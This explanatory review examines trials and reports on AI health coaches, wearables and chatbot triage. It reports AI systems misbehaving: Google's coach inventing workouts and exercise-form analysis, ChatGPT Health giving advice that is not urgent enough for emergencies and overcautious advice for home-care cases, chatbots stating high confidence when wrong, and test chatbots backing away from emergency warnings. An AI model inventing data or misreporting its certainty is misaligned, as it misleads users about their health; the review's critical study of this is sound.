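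One group got no PEARL messages but still got the Fitbit app's ordinary reminders to move. The other three groups got one message a day from the same library of about 155. Each message belonged to one of six themes, such as planning, ability or the benefits of exercise, and arrived at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m.

For the random group, software picked the combination at random. For the survey group, it favoured themes that matched the obstacles people had reported when they joined. Someone who scored low on planning, for example, got more messages about planning, and the rule stayed the same throughout the trial. For the adaptive group, a contextual bandit chose the combination and learned from the results.

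The bandit's reward was the relative change in steps after a message:

reward = (steps in the next 24 hours − usual steps) / usual steps

Each person's usual step count was their average from the month before the trial, calculated separately for weekdays and weekends and for the two delivery times. The reward is the change in steps divided by this usual count. If someone who usually walks 5,000 steps walks 5,600 after a message, the reward is 0.12. An extra 600 steps therefore count twice as much for a person who usually walks 3,000 as for one who usually walks 6,000.

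Every night, a model made of decision trees predicted the reward of each of the 12 combinations for each person. It used their age, weight, survey answers, recent steps and reactions to earlier messages. The bandit then either chose the combination with the highest predicted reward or picked one at random to keep learning.

Once a week, the researchers retrained the model on data from everyone in the adaptive group. Some combinations appeared in that data far more often than others, only because an earlier version had favoured them. To correct for this, the training gave each result a weight:

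weight = chance that the new version would send this message / chance that the old version sent it

If the old version sent a message 10% of the time and the new one would send it 30% of the time, each result recorded after the old version sent that message counts three times.

The paper is inconsistent about how often the bandit chose messages at random. It defines ε (not the ε of differential privacy) as the chance of a random choice and sets it at 0.7 or 0.8. But it also states that a lower ε means more random choices, which would be true only if ε were the chance of following the model. So either 70% to 80% of the adaptive group's messages were random, or only 20% to 30% were. If the higher range is correct, PEARL tested only weak personalisation.

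The analysis covered 7,711 people, which is 57% of those enrolled, although the paper prints 68%. Of the people analysed, 86% were women. The table gives the differences in daily steps, adjusted for each group's steps before the trial. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 | 95% interval, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive and no prompts | +296 | +210 | 46 to 374 |
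| Adaptive and random | +218 | +147 | −15 to 309 |
| Adaptive and survey-based | +238 | +135 | −25 to 295 |
| Random and no prompts | +78 | +63 | −102 to 228 |
| Survey-based and no prompts | +58 | +75 | −87 to 237 |

In the first month, the adaptive prompts did better than every alternative. But the researchers had chosen the second month for their main test, with four comparisons: adaptive with random, adaptive with survey-based, survey-based with random, and random with no prompts. None was statistically significant. The 210-step gain over no prompts was significant, but that comparison was not one of the four, even though the paper's abstract presents it among the prespecified primary analyses.

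According to the commentary on lifestyle behaviours, the adaptive group gained 200 to 300 more steps than the random and fixed groups after both one and two months. PEARL's final results don't support that for the second month, but they don't show that personalisation had stopped working either, because the intervals include gains of about 300 steps. The researchers registered the trial retrospectively on ClinicalTrials.gov, which makes it harder for outsiders to check which comparisons they planned.

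It is also unclear what the bandit had learned. Its model relied most on step counts from before the trial (importance 1.23), weight (1.19) and age (1.17). The most important measure of recent behaviour was the previous day's steps (0.88). Importance measures how much an input helped the model sort people and days, not how many steps it added. Still, the personalisation seems to have depended more on a few stable facts than on daily data.

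The adaptive group also got more messages about ability than the random group, and more messages in the afternoon. Users rated ability the highest of the themes. Part of the adaptive group's advantage may therefore have come from finding messages that suit most people. A fifth group in which everyone received the most successful theme at the most successful time would have tested this.

Lee, Hegde and colleagues suggest that the gain shrank because the bandit's reward counted only the next 24 hours. It did not penalise a message that worked today but made people tired of messages next month. They also warn that pooling everyone's data makes participants' results depend on one another, so some secondary results may look more certain than they are.

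The survey at the end of the trial shows that users' opinions are weak evidence. In the adaptive group, 37% of respondents rated the messages' customisation favourably, compared with 27% in the random group. But in the group that received no messages, 11% of respondents also rated the customisation favourably, and 49% would have recommended the messages to friends or family.

A gain of 210 steps is about two minutes of walking. The researchers argue that this could matter across a large population if it lasted. PEARL did not measure fitness, weight or disease.

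### An AI programme against human coaches

The strongest trial with a medical outcome is reported in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 368 overweight or obese adults with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for diabetes). They randomly referred each person to either an app or a year-long programme of human coaching, mostly by video.

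The protocol, Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues' *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (2024), describes an app called Sweetch, which collects a person's location, calendar, steps and sleep in the background. Users log food and medication, and a wireless scale sends their weight. The software tries to identify what is holding the person back. For example, a full calendar suggests they may lack opportunity. It then sends a message meant for that obstacle, checks whether the person acts on it and adjusts the next message. No human coach takes part.

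Participants succeeded if they met at least one of three targets after 12 months and their HbA1c stayed below 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes:

- they lost at least 5% of their weight;
- they lost at least 4% and did at least 150 minutes of physical activity a week;
- their HbA1c fell by at least 0.2 percentage points.

The researchers wanted to know whether the app was about as good as the coaches, so they used a non-inferiority design. Before the trial, they chose the largest disadvantage they would accept, which was 15 percentage points. The app would pass if

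lower limit of (app's success rate − coaches' success rate) > −15 points

The success rates were 31.7% with the app and 31.9% with the coaches. The difference was −0.2 percentage points, with a lower limit of −8.2, so the app passed.

The margin was generous. The coaches had a success rate of 31.9%, so an app that fell 15 points short would have helped only about half as many people. The observed result was much better than that, but it is still consistent with a true success rate of about 24% for the app.

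The trial also had no group without a programme, so it relies on earlier evidence that human coaching works. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) cites the original study of the human-led programme, which found that adults who completed the programme were 58% less likely to develop type 2 diabetes. That is good evidence for the programme in general but doesn't show how many of these 368 people would have met a target without help.

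The HbA1c target makes this a practical problem. Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, give the results for each target:

| Target | App | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5% weight loss | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| At least 4% weight loss and 150 minutes of activity a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| HbA1c down by at least 0.2 points (people who started in the prediabetes range) | 26.9% | 26.9% |

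The newer trial's abstract wrongly gives the middle row as the combined result. The HbA1c target had the highest success rate, and some people may reach it without coaching. In Alive-PD, an older trial described in *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*, average HbA1c fell by 0.26 points over six months with an automated programme and by 0.18 with usual care. Most of the fall would therefore have happened without the programme. The programme still did better than usual care, a kind of result the newer trial could not produce.

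The app's clearest advantage was participation. Of the people referred to the app, 93.4% started its programme, compared with 82.7% of those referred to the coaches. Completion rates were 63.9% for the app and 50.3% for the coaches, although completion meant eight weeks of use for the app and at least eight sessions for the coaches. The human programme was also easier to join than usual, because the researchers covered its cost and paused enrolment when no course was about to start. The app's higher participation did not lead to better results. EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* describes a follow-up study of how participants experienced the two programmes.

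Participants got a scale, lessons, reminders and messages based on their data all at once, so nobody knows which of them produced the benefit, if there was one. To find out whether the location and calendar data helped, researchers would have to compare the app with a version that did not use that data.

The nearest evidence is a study of 1,048 adults in rural India, described by Ekwunife and colleagues. Some participants got WhatsApp messages personalised by AI, while others got fixed messages. After six months, the groups did not differ in body mass index or in the odds of being active for half an hour a day. The study did not assign people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

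The American trial excluded people taking medicines that affect glucose or weight. A doctor who rated the trial for McMaster University's PREVENTION+ service thought the main question was how either programme compares with GLP-1 drugs, the recent weight-loss medicines, and expected the drugs to do better.

### Diets based on predicted glucose

Personalised nutrition has a longer record of trials against ordinary good advice. It began with Zeevi, Korem and colleagues' *Personalized Nutrition by Prediction of Glycemic Responses* (2015), in which 800 people in Israel wore glucose sensors for a week and logged their meals. The researchers trained a model on the meals, blood tests, habits and gut bacteria. Its predictions of the glucose rise after a meal correlated with the measured rise at 0.68, compared with 0.38 for predictions from carbohydrate content alone. In 100 new people, the model's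 correlation was 0.70.

That was a real improvement in prediction, but it left about half of the variation unexplained.

Ben-Yacov and colleagues (2021) tested a diet based on such predictions in *Personalized Postprandial Glucose Response–Targeting Diet Versus Mediterranean Diet for Glycemic Control in Prediabetes*. They assigned 225 adults to one of the two diets for six months. Time with blood glucose above 140 mg/dL fell by 1.3 hours a day on the personalised diet and 0.3 hours on the Mediterranean diet. HbA1c fell by 0.16 percentage points on the personalised diet and 0.08 on the Mediterranean diet. The difference in HbA1c is small but statistically significant, and the Mediterranean diet is a good diet to be compared with. But people on the personalised diet also ate less carbohydrate, so general advice to cut carbohydrate might have produced some of the same benefit.

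A trial in New York found that a personalised diet had no advantage for weight loss. Popp and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Personalized Diet to Reduce Postprandial Glycemic Response vs a Low-fat Diet on Weight Loss*, studied 204 adults with obesity and abnormal glucose metabolism. After six months, people on the personalised diet had lost 3.3% of their weight and people on the low-fat diet 4.3%, a difference that chance could explain. The two trials are compatible, because a diet can lower glucose peaks without causing more weight loss. But the New York result is more relevant to someone who buys a glucose sensor to lose weight.

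The company ZOE combines glucose predictions with data on blood fats, gut bacteria and health history. In *Effects of a personalized nutrition program on cardiometabolic health* (2024), Bermingham and colleagues compared its programme with standard American dietary advice in 347 adults over 18 weeks. Triglycerides, a type of blood fat, fell by 0.13 mmol/L more with the programme, but LDL cholesterol, the other main outcome, did not differ significantly. The programme included an app and much more tailored guidance than the standard advice, so the trial tested the whole package rather than the predictions alone.

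*Effect of personalized nutrition on health-related behaviour change* (Celis-Morales et al., 2017) reports an older European trial, Food4Me, that came closer to testing whether extra personal data helps. Researchers assigned 1,607 adults to general advice or to advice personalised using diet alone, diet plus body measurements and blood tests, or all of these plus genes. After six months, people given personalised advice reported healthier diets than those given general advice. Adding the blood tests and genes made no detectable difference.

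Apps that combine AI with glucose sensors have weaker evidence. The review by Ekwunife and colleagues, which covers studies published up to August 2026, includes two studies of such an app, from the company January AI. In one, the share of time that healthy users spent in the target glucose range rose from 74.7% at the start to 85.5% after 33 days. Neither study had a comparison group, so the app may not have caused the improvement. People may eat more carefully because they are wearing a sensor, and an unusually bad first week tends to be followed by a better one whatever they do.

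### Trials of language-model coaches

Trials of language-model coaches are still small. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested an exercise app with 54 Apple Watch owners for four weeks. For 26 of them, the app included a chatbot that discussed their goals, helped them write weekly plans and sent personal messages. The other 28 had the same goals, charts and reminders but no language model, and made their plans from a menu.

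Both groups became more active, and the proportion who met the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. The chatbot group had no clear advantage in steps, exercise time, distance or energy burned. Its members spent more than five times as long in the app and reported enjoying exercise more, being kinder to themselves when they missed a goal, and believing more strongly that their activity was good for them.

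Jörke and colleagues suggest that these changes in attitude may help people stay active later, but the four-week trial was too short to test this. They also did not test whether chance could explain the survey results. The trial was too small to detect a modest difference in activity, and they estimate that doing so would have taken hundreds of people. All participants had long interviews with the researchers and received at least $126, which may have encouraged both groups to exercise.

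The smallest trial looks more positive. Kedoin, Itoh and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Preliminary Effects of AI-Generated Personalized Sleep Feedback*, studied 25 players from one girls' high school soccer team in Japan. For four weeks, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, wrote 12 of them a message each morning based on the previous night's Fitbit data. Each message compared that night with the player's own average and suggested one thing to do. The other 13 got general sleep tips, also written by GPT-4o, so the trial tested personalised AI messages against generic AI messages.

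| Outcome | Difference in favour of personal messages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep efficiency (share of time in bed spent asleep) | 2 percentage points | 0.5 to 4 |
| Total sleep | 21 minutes | −5.5 to 41.5 |
| Time awake during the night | 7.5 minutes less | 16 less to 2.5 more |

Two percentage points of sleep efficiency is eight minutes of sleep for a player who spends six hours and 40 minutes in bed. Measuring efficiency requires detecting when someone is awake, which wrist devices do badly. The players who got personal messages also reported better sleep and mood, but they knew which messages they were getting.

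Kedoin and colleagues made 11 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and five favoured the personal messages at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chance alone would normally produce fewer, although related outcomes tend to be correlated. Teammates could also have shared their messages with one another, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The researchers did not record whether anyone read the messages, and they registered the trial five months after it ended. They present the results as a reason for a larger trial.

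Other trials are planned or unfinished. *Personalized Machine Learning Intervention to Improve Sleep Quality Using Wearable Technology* (Quezada Reyes and Trejo, 2026) describes one with 32 adults in Mexico City. Half receive generic sleep advice, and half receive advice on the measurements that best predict their own sleep score, according to Shapley values. The main outcome is that score, which a Samsung watch calculates from its own data. The model may therefore learn how Samsung calculates the score, and participants could raise the score without feeling or functioning better. The trial also uses a sleep questionnaire as a separate check.

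*The Effects of AI-Guided Exercise and a Smart Ring on Arterial Stiffness* sets out a plan to test Oura's language-model coach by measuring how stiff people's arteries are. This outcome is more independent because Oura can't change it by updating a score.

### Dropout, harms and products that change

Randomisation makes groups similar at the start, but they can become different as people leave. PEARL's analysis included 55% of the people assigned to no prompts and 59% of those assigned to adaptive prompts. Some had withdrawn, some had recorded too few days of steps, and others turned out not to meet the entry rules. The benefit of the prompts would look too small if inactive people were more likely to leave the group without prompts, and too large if the daily messages made inactive people leave.

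The problem is much worse in studies without a comparison group. Ekwunife and colleagues describe a study of 3,933 users of the coaching app Lark, of whom only 414 supplied a weight after 12 months. Those 414 had lost an average of 4.1% of their body weight. If nobody else lost any weight, the average loss for all users would be 0.4%.

Many studies also measure outcomes too soon. During the first phase of one trial in the review by Yang and colleagues, heart patients took 10% to 17% more steps in the hour after a text message. Another trial in the review, by the same lead researcher, found no significant difference in steps after three or six months. People may walk after a prompt and then sit more later in the day, or stop noticing the prompts.

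Researchers rarely set out to measure harm. PEARL's planned outcomes were steps, engagement and survey answers, so the trial can't show whether the extra walking caused injuries. Kedoin and colleagues recorded no adverse events, but only 12 people received the AI messages. A harm that affects one person in 20 would not occur at all in more than half of groups that small.

Another possible harm is that sleep data makes people anxious. *Using consumer sleep trackers for sleep extension interventions* reports that none of the participants in two trials said tracking had made them more anxious. But they had human coaches who could reassure them after a bad night, so someone using an app alone might react differently.

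Before their trial, Bloom's developers tested its safety filters on 600 example exchanges they had written and collected. The filters caught at least 96% of the harmful ones. The developers say this kind of test can reduce risk but not eliminate it. It also doesn't count the people who follow poor advice that no filter would flag, such as a training plan that is slightly too hard.

By the time a trial is published, the product it tested may have changed. The diabetes trial began in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed. PEARL collected its data in 2024, and Google had replaced the Fitbit app by the time the results came out in November 2026. None of the completed trials described here tested Google Health Coach, Health in ChatGPT or Claude's health connections.

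A product can also change during a trial. PEARL's bandit retrained every week while people were still joining, so people who enrolled in June got messages based on months more data than people who enrolled in February did. Kedoin and colleagues avoided this by keeping the model and its instructions fixed for the whole study. This makes the result easier to interpret but limits it to one version of an ageing system.

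The Oura trial instead gives participants the coach that customers use, with an added instruction to encourage moderate exercise. The result will be closer to what a customer would experience, but Oura controls the updates, so the coach's advice may change during the trial. If the researchers record which version each participant used and when, they can at least check whether an update changed the effect.

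## Observed behaviour of products in use

Randomised trials have mostly tested older or experimental systems. Evidence on the AI coaches people use now comes mainly from journalists, outside researchers, users' complaints and the companies' own figures.

### A grade for ten years of watch data

In January 2026, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT Health ten years of his Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. According to his column, he first asked for recommendations and warning signs. ChatGPT suggested that he talk to his doctor about a rise in his resting heart rate, and praised his sleep and activity. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and it gave him an F.

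When he questioned the grade, ChatGPT replied that it was a rough estimate based only on device data and that his medical records would allow a more useful one. He connected the records, asked again and got a D. Claude, which also had his Apple Health data, gave him a C.

Fowler's doctor rejected the F and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called ChatGPT's analysis baseless and questioned some of Claude's too. To check Fowler's heart health more closely, his doctor ordered a blood test that neither chatbot had suggested. It included lipoprotein(a), a particle that raises the risk of heart disease.

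ChatGPT based much of its negative assessment on the VO2 max estimate from Fowler's Apple Watch, even after it had access to his weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. It also emphasised heart rate variability, which Topol thought too imprecise to be the main basis for an assessment. Claude gave Fowler's VO2 max a D+. Apple Watches often underestimate VO2 max, so a grade that depends heavily on their estimate can be wrong even if the rest of the analysis is sound.

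The evidence about which inputs mattered comes from the chatbots' own explanations, which may not reflect how they produced the grades. When Fowler repeated the question, ChatGPT's grade ranged from F to B, and Claude's from C to B−. The rise from F to D after he connected his medical records is smaller than ChatGPT's range, so it doesn't show that the records made a difference. In some conversations ChatGPT failed to use his age, sex or recent blood tests, which may explain part of the variation.

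OpenAI told Fowler that it could not reproduce such wide swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently in each conversation, and that it was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said that chatbots' answers naturally vary and that Claude can give only general context for health data, not a personalised clinical analysis. Both chatbots graded Fowler's heart, although they had declined to estimate when he would die.

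He got better results from narrower requests, such as charting his data or showing how his activity had changed after he had children. A user can check these answers against the records, but there is no agreed standard for a letter grade.

The test covered one man and an early version of the product. The version that followed in July runs on newer models, but OpenAI's launch announcement includes no figures on how consistently it answers the same question.

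Raters in Tan and colleagues' comparison of sleep advice gave GPT Health 4.90 out of 5 for safety. The two physicians among them gave it only 3.80 for data accuracy, so advice that seems harmless can still misstate the person's record.

### How urgently ChatGPT Health told people to seek care

The largest structured test of ChatGPT Health examined triage, the process of deciding how urgently someone needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each of the 60 descriptions had 16 variants, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

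The researchers collected all 960 responses between 9 and 11 January 2026, when the product ran on GPT-5-mini. Three doctors had set the correct level of urgency for each description. For half of the descriptions, only one level was correct:

| Correct advice | Descriptions | Responses | Responses that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
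| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to an emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For patients who could have stayed at home, it was too cautious in 83 of 128 responses (65%), usually suggesting a doctor's appointment, but it sent none of them to an emergency department.

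The 52% error rate comes from four emergency descriptions that covered only two illnesses, so it does not apply to emergencies in general. ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about an asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In separate tests of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it recognised the emergency in all 128 responses.

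Adding measurements to the description raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly by reducing false alarms. The share of home-care cases with overcautious advice fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. The measurements did not help with emergencies, where 56.2% of responses were not urgent enough with measurements and 46.9% without, a difference that chance could explain. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

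Irrelevant measurements may have suppressed a safety feature. One description was of a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description left out laboratory results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal results, although normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

In borderline cases, a comment from a friend or relative made ChatGPT Health more likely to change its advice (13.3% of responses, versus 3.3% without one). Nearly all the changed advice was still within the range the doctors accepted. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one. For ketoacidosis with laboratory results, the advice was not urgent enough for four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

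### How much the test format mattered

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold." The company also told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. The researchers had required the product to choose one of four urgency levels based on a single message. They had already addressed part of this objection, arguing that real patients would give less complete information than the study's descriptions contained.

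*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format caused the errors. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one variant of each of the 60 descriptions in four formats. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available where they worked.

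| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all cases | Not urgent enough, four emergency descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The models appeared to make more errors in free text, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection would suggest. But their free-text answers to the emergencies typically told the patient to get seen that day, and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Two AI judges scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who checked two of these answers considered both safe and appropriate. Some of the measured error therefore came from reducing a conditional plan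 to one of four categories.

In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers argued that natural conversation fixed the models' poor triage, but they withdrew that general claim after the larger test.

Their results don't show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies reliably. They point out that it got only one of the four emergencies wrong in the variants they used, an error rate of 25% instead of 52%. But ChatGPT Health got only one of the 16 variants of the asthma case without measurements right, and their comparison happens to include that one. The doctor who checked the answers also doubted that this patient had to go to an emergency department, so part of the dispute is about medicine, not AI. That doubt does not extend to ketoacidosis with laboratory results, which all six models classified as an emergency in every format.

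Tests with several messages would come closer to normal use. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a newer triage benchmark, notes that a single message can't show whether a system changes its advice when a patient discloses something new. A longer conversation can also make the advice worse. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests in which simulated patients talked to three health chatbots built for South Africa, Kenya and India. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies but then backed away from their warnings. User satisfaction scores would have rewarded this behaviour. The developers fixed the faults before releasing the revised chatbots or expanding their use.

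### Tests of newer models

The later triage studies test general chatbots on other illnesses, without connected health data, and none repeats the January test on the current Health in ChatGPT. The table shows results from *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (questions about breathing problems) and *Large language models for late-life depression*.

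| Subject | Chatbot | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems (150 answers each) | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Depression in older people (90 answers each) | ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| | Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| | Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

These error rates are much lower than those for ChatGPT Health in January, but the cases were different, so comparing the rates doesn't measure progress. Serious cases remained harder. ChatGPT-5.5's advice was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk breathing cases, and ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 answers in the depression study.

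Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not help users tell when it has underestimated an emergency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their triage ratings, so their stated confidence carried little information.

OpenAI's own evidence is more favourable. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing answers from the company's models with answers written by other physicians. They found that answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, missed fewer warning signs than those from older models or the other physicians. OpenAI also monitors real conversations and reported in June that the share of health responses with a possible factual error had fallen by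 71% in two months.

OpenAI did not publish the share of responses that were flagged. If it had started at 1%, a 71% fall would leave about 2.9 million flagged responses per billion. The monitoring covers factual errors but not what happened to the people who read them.

### Invented workouts and wrong nutrition data

Complaints about Google's health coach began soon after its launch. In June, *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’* (Blake, 2026) reported that some users considered its fitness advice "unhinged". By August, the complaints were about invented facts. TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* describes a Fitbit Inspire owner whose workout summary analysed their exercise form, which the device cannot measure. Other users reported summaries of workouts that never happened.

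In September, TechRadar's *‘This is a neverending fight’* reported that the app was also recording wrong nutrition data, which one user called "almost dangerous". Such errors are a nuisance for most people, but they could seriously harm someone with diabetes who uses a meal's carbohydrate content to choose an insulin dose.

Google responded with software updates. Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months*, found the app much improved by early August but thought the AI still remembered too much and gave users too little control over their data. One of the later updates let people hide the coach, as reported in TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach*, but hiding it doesn't correct its mistakes for people who still use it. In November, Persaud (2026), in *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?*, was still explaining how to turn it off.

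Users were still complaining at the end of November, when Stinson (2026) reported in *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* that even devoted Fitbit users disliked the AI coach.

These complaints show that the faults exist, but not how common they are. Estimating that would also require the number of people who use the coach. People with a bad experience are more likely to post about it, and a device launch can increase complaints simply by adding users. Complaints can also understate a problem. The Fitbit Inspire owner noticed the invented analysis because the device could not have produced it, but a user might not notice an invented sleep figure that was plausible.

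OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* lists Fowler's test as an AI incident, but the entry is an AI-written summary of news coverage. It gives no count of users who received such assessments or came to harm.

### Reports of benefit and harm

Michigan Public (2026) reports that ChatGPT urged a woman in New York to get an immediate evaluation for a possible risk of bleeding. Doctors eventually diagnosed her with immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare disorder in which the immune system destroys the blood cells that help clotting. She believes she might not have reached the emergency room in time if ChatGPT had been less insistent.

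Amy Gleason, an American health official, also gave a favourable account of ChatGPT Health. Her daughter, who has a rare disease, used it. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) contrasts the daughter's experience with Fowler's.

The case of the woman in New York is good evidence that a chatbot can prompt someone to get care they urgently need. Like the complaints about Google, it doesn't show how often this happens. It also can't show what she would have done without ChatGPT, since worsening symptoms might have sent her to hospital anyway.

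Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, describes a false alarm. Data from his wearables led him to seek medical checks, and he had several doctor and emergency room appointments over a month. Doctors, nurses and paramedics all dismissed the data as unreliable and did their own tests, which found nothing wrong. He thought it was good that the data had made him get checked, but wondered if constant tracking had made him too aware of small changes.

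Documented errors are easier to find than documented injuries. The editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites a study of four major chatbots in which some answers left out emergency precautions about miscarriage or recommended water for infants, which is unsafe. The chatbots were answering test questions, so the errors show a danger but not that anyone was harmed. Healthcare Brew mentions a lawsuit that accuses ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach", but the allegation concerns the general chatbot, not advice based on connected health data.

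### What monitoring after release would have to record

To weigh the rescues against the false alarms, a company would have to follow everyone who got advice, including people with nothing to report. In a hypothetical case, a million people ask a coach about symptoms and it tells 10,000 of them to see a doctor within a day.

| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Saw a doctor within a day, as advised | 4,700 |
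| Of those, had an illness that needed prompt treatment | 300 |
| Of those, would have gone in time without the advice | 200 |
| Suffered harm from unnecessary tests or treatment | 20 |
| Were told they could wait, and became seriously ill as a result | 50 |

The coach could produce 300 stories like that of the woman in New York, but it helped only 100 people and harmed 70. The company could miss all of this if it recorded only how many users were satisfied.

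Whether people follow the advice is easy to overlook. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of older triage tools in real use, includes a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which 53% of people told to seek emergency care did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. They may have recovered, gone elsewhere or ignored a correct warning, and the tool would be judged differently in each case. No study in the review reported a serious injury caused by AI triage, but a study can only report injuries its researchers can detect.

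People whom a coach wrongly reassures are the hardest to track, because they may never contact the company again. Companies whose products already connect to medical records could check for later hospital visits with users' consent, although this would use sensitive data for another purpose. Records still can't show what one person would have done without the advice. A company could estimate this for a whole group by releasing a feature to users in random order and comparing those who have it with those still waiting.

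Monitoring also has to cover the places where people ask for advice. OpenAI reports that more than 70% of health conversations among early users of ChatGPT Health took place outside the dedicated health space, so checks on that space alone would have missed most of them.

Each record also needs to include the version of the model that gave the advice, as in a trial. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, and by July it was offering paying users GPT-5.6 Sol for health questions. *Testing the Black Box* calls for stable version numbers, public logs of changes that affect health advice, and regular safety reports like those expected of medical device makers.

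## How users and clinicians rely on the advice

Advice can help or harm people only if they follow it. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this in experiments because they know which advice is wrong. Surveys can't measure it because they record how much people say they trust a system, without checking whether the system was right.

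### Equal trust, different results

In an invented example, a coach gives three people the same 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct. Maya follows all of them. Omar follows 75 and is fairly good at spotting the bad ones. Lena also follows 75 but picks them at random. A decision counts as right if the person follows correct advice or ignores wrong advice.

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions |
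|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Omar | 70 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85 |
| Lena | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 65 |

Omar and Lena would give the same answer if a survey asked how often they follow the coach, but Omar makes 20 more correct decisions than Lena. Lena would do better if she always followed the coach. Making users more sceptical therefore helps only if they become sceptical of advice that is wrong.

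The count also gives every mistake equal weight. If one of the ten correct recommendations that Omar ignored was to go to hospital for chest pain, he could end up much worse off than Maya.

### What people say about accuracy

*Too Much Trust?* (Karow, November 2026) describes an "accuracy perception gap" in wearables. Measuring this gap requires knowing both how accurate people think a given reading is and how accurate that reading actually is. Surveys usually measure only perceived accuracy, and they tend to cover a device's data as a whole rather than specific readings.

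*How Wearables Shape Sleep and Health Behaviors* (Kaye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed employees of a multinational health technology company in 2024. Of the 1,023 who used a wearable, 60% were confident that its data was accurate. Only 16% of the invited employees completed the survey, and people who work in health technology may not think like other users. Trust was higher in *Perspectives of people with diabetes on AI-integrated wearable devices* (2025), where about 80% of participants with diabetes trusted the accuracy of wearables to a great or moderate degree.

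Neither figure shows that people trust wearables too much. Confidence is justified for resting heart rate during sleep, but not for one night's deep sleep or a VO2 max estimate. A doctor quoted in the American Medical Association's *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables* similarly considers wearables good at tracking heart rate, steps and activity, but advises caution with calories, stress scores, fitness age and detailed sleep stages. A survey that asked about each measurement separately could show where people's beliefs differ from the results of accuracy studies.

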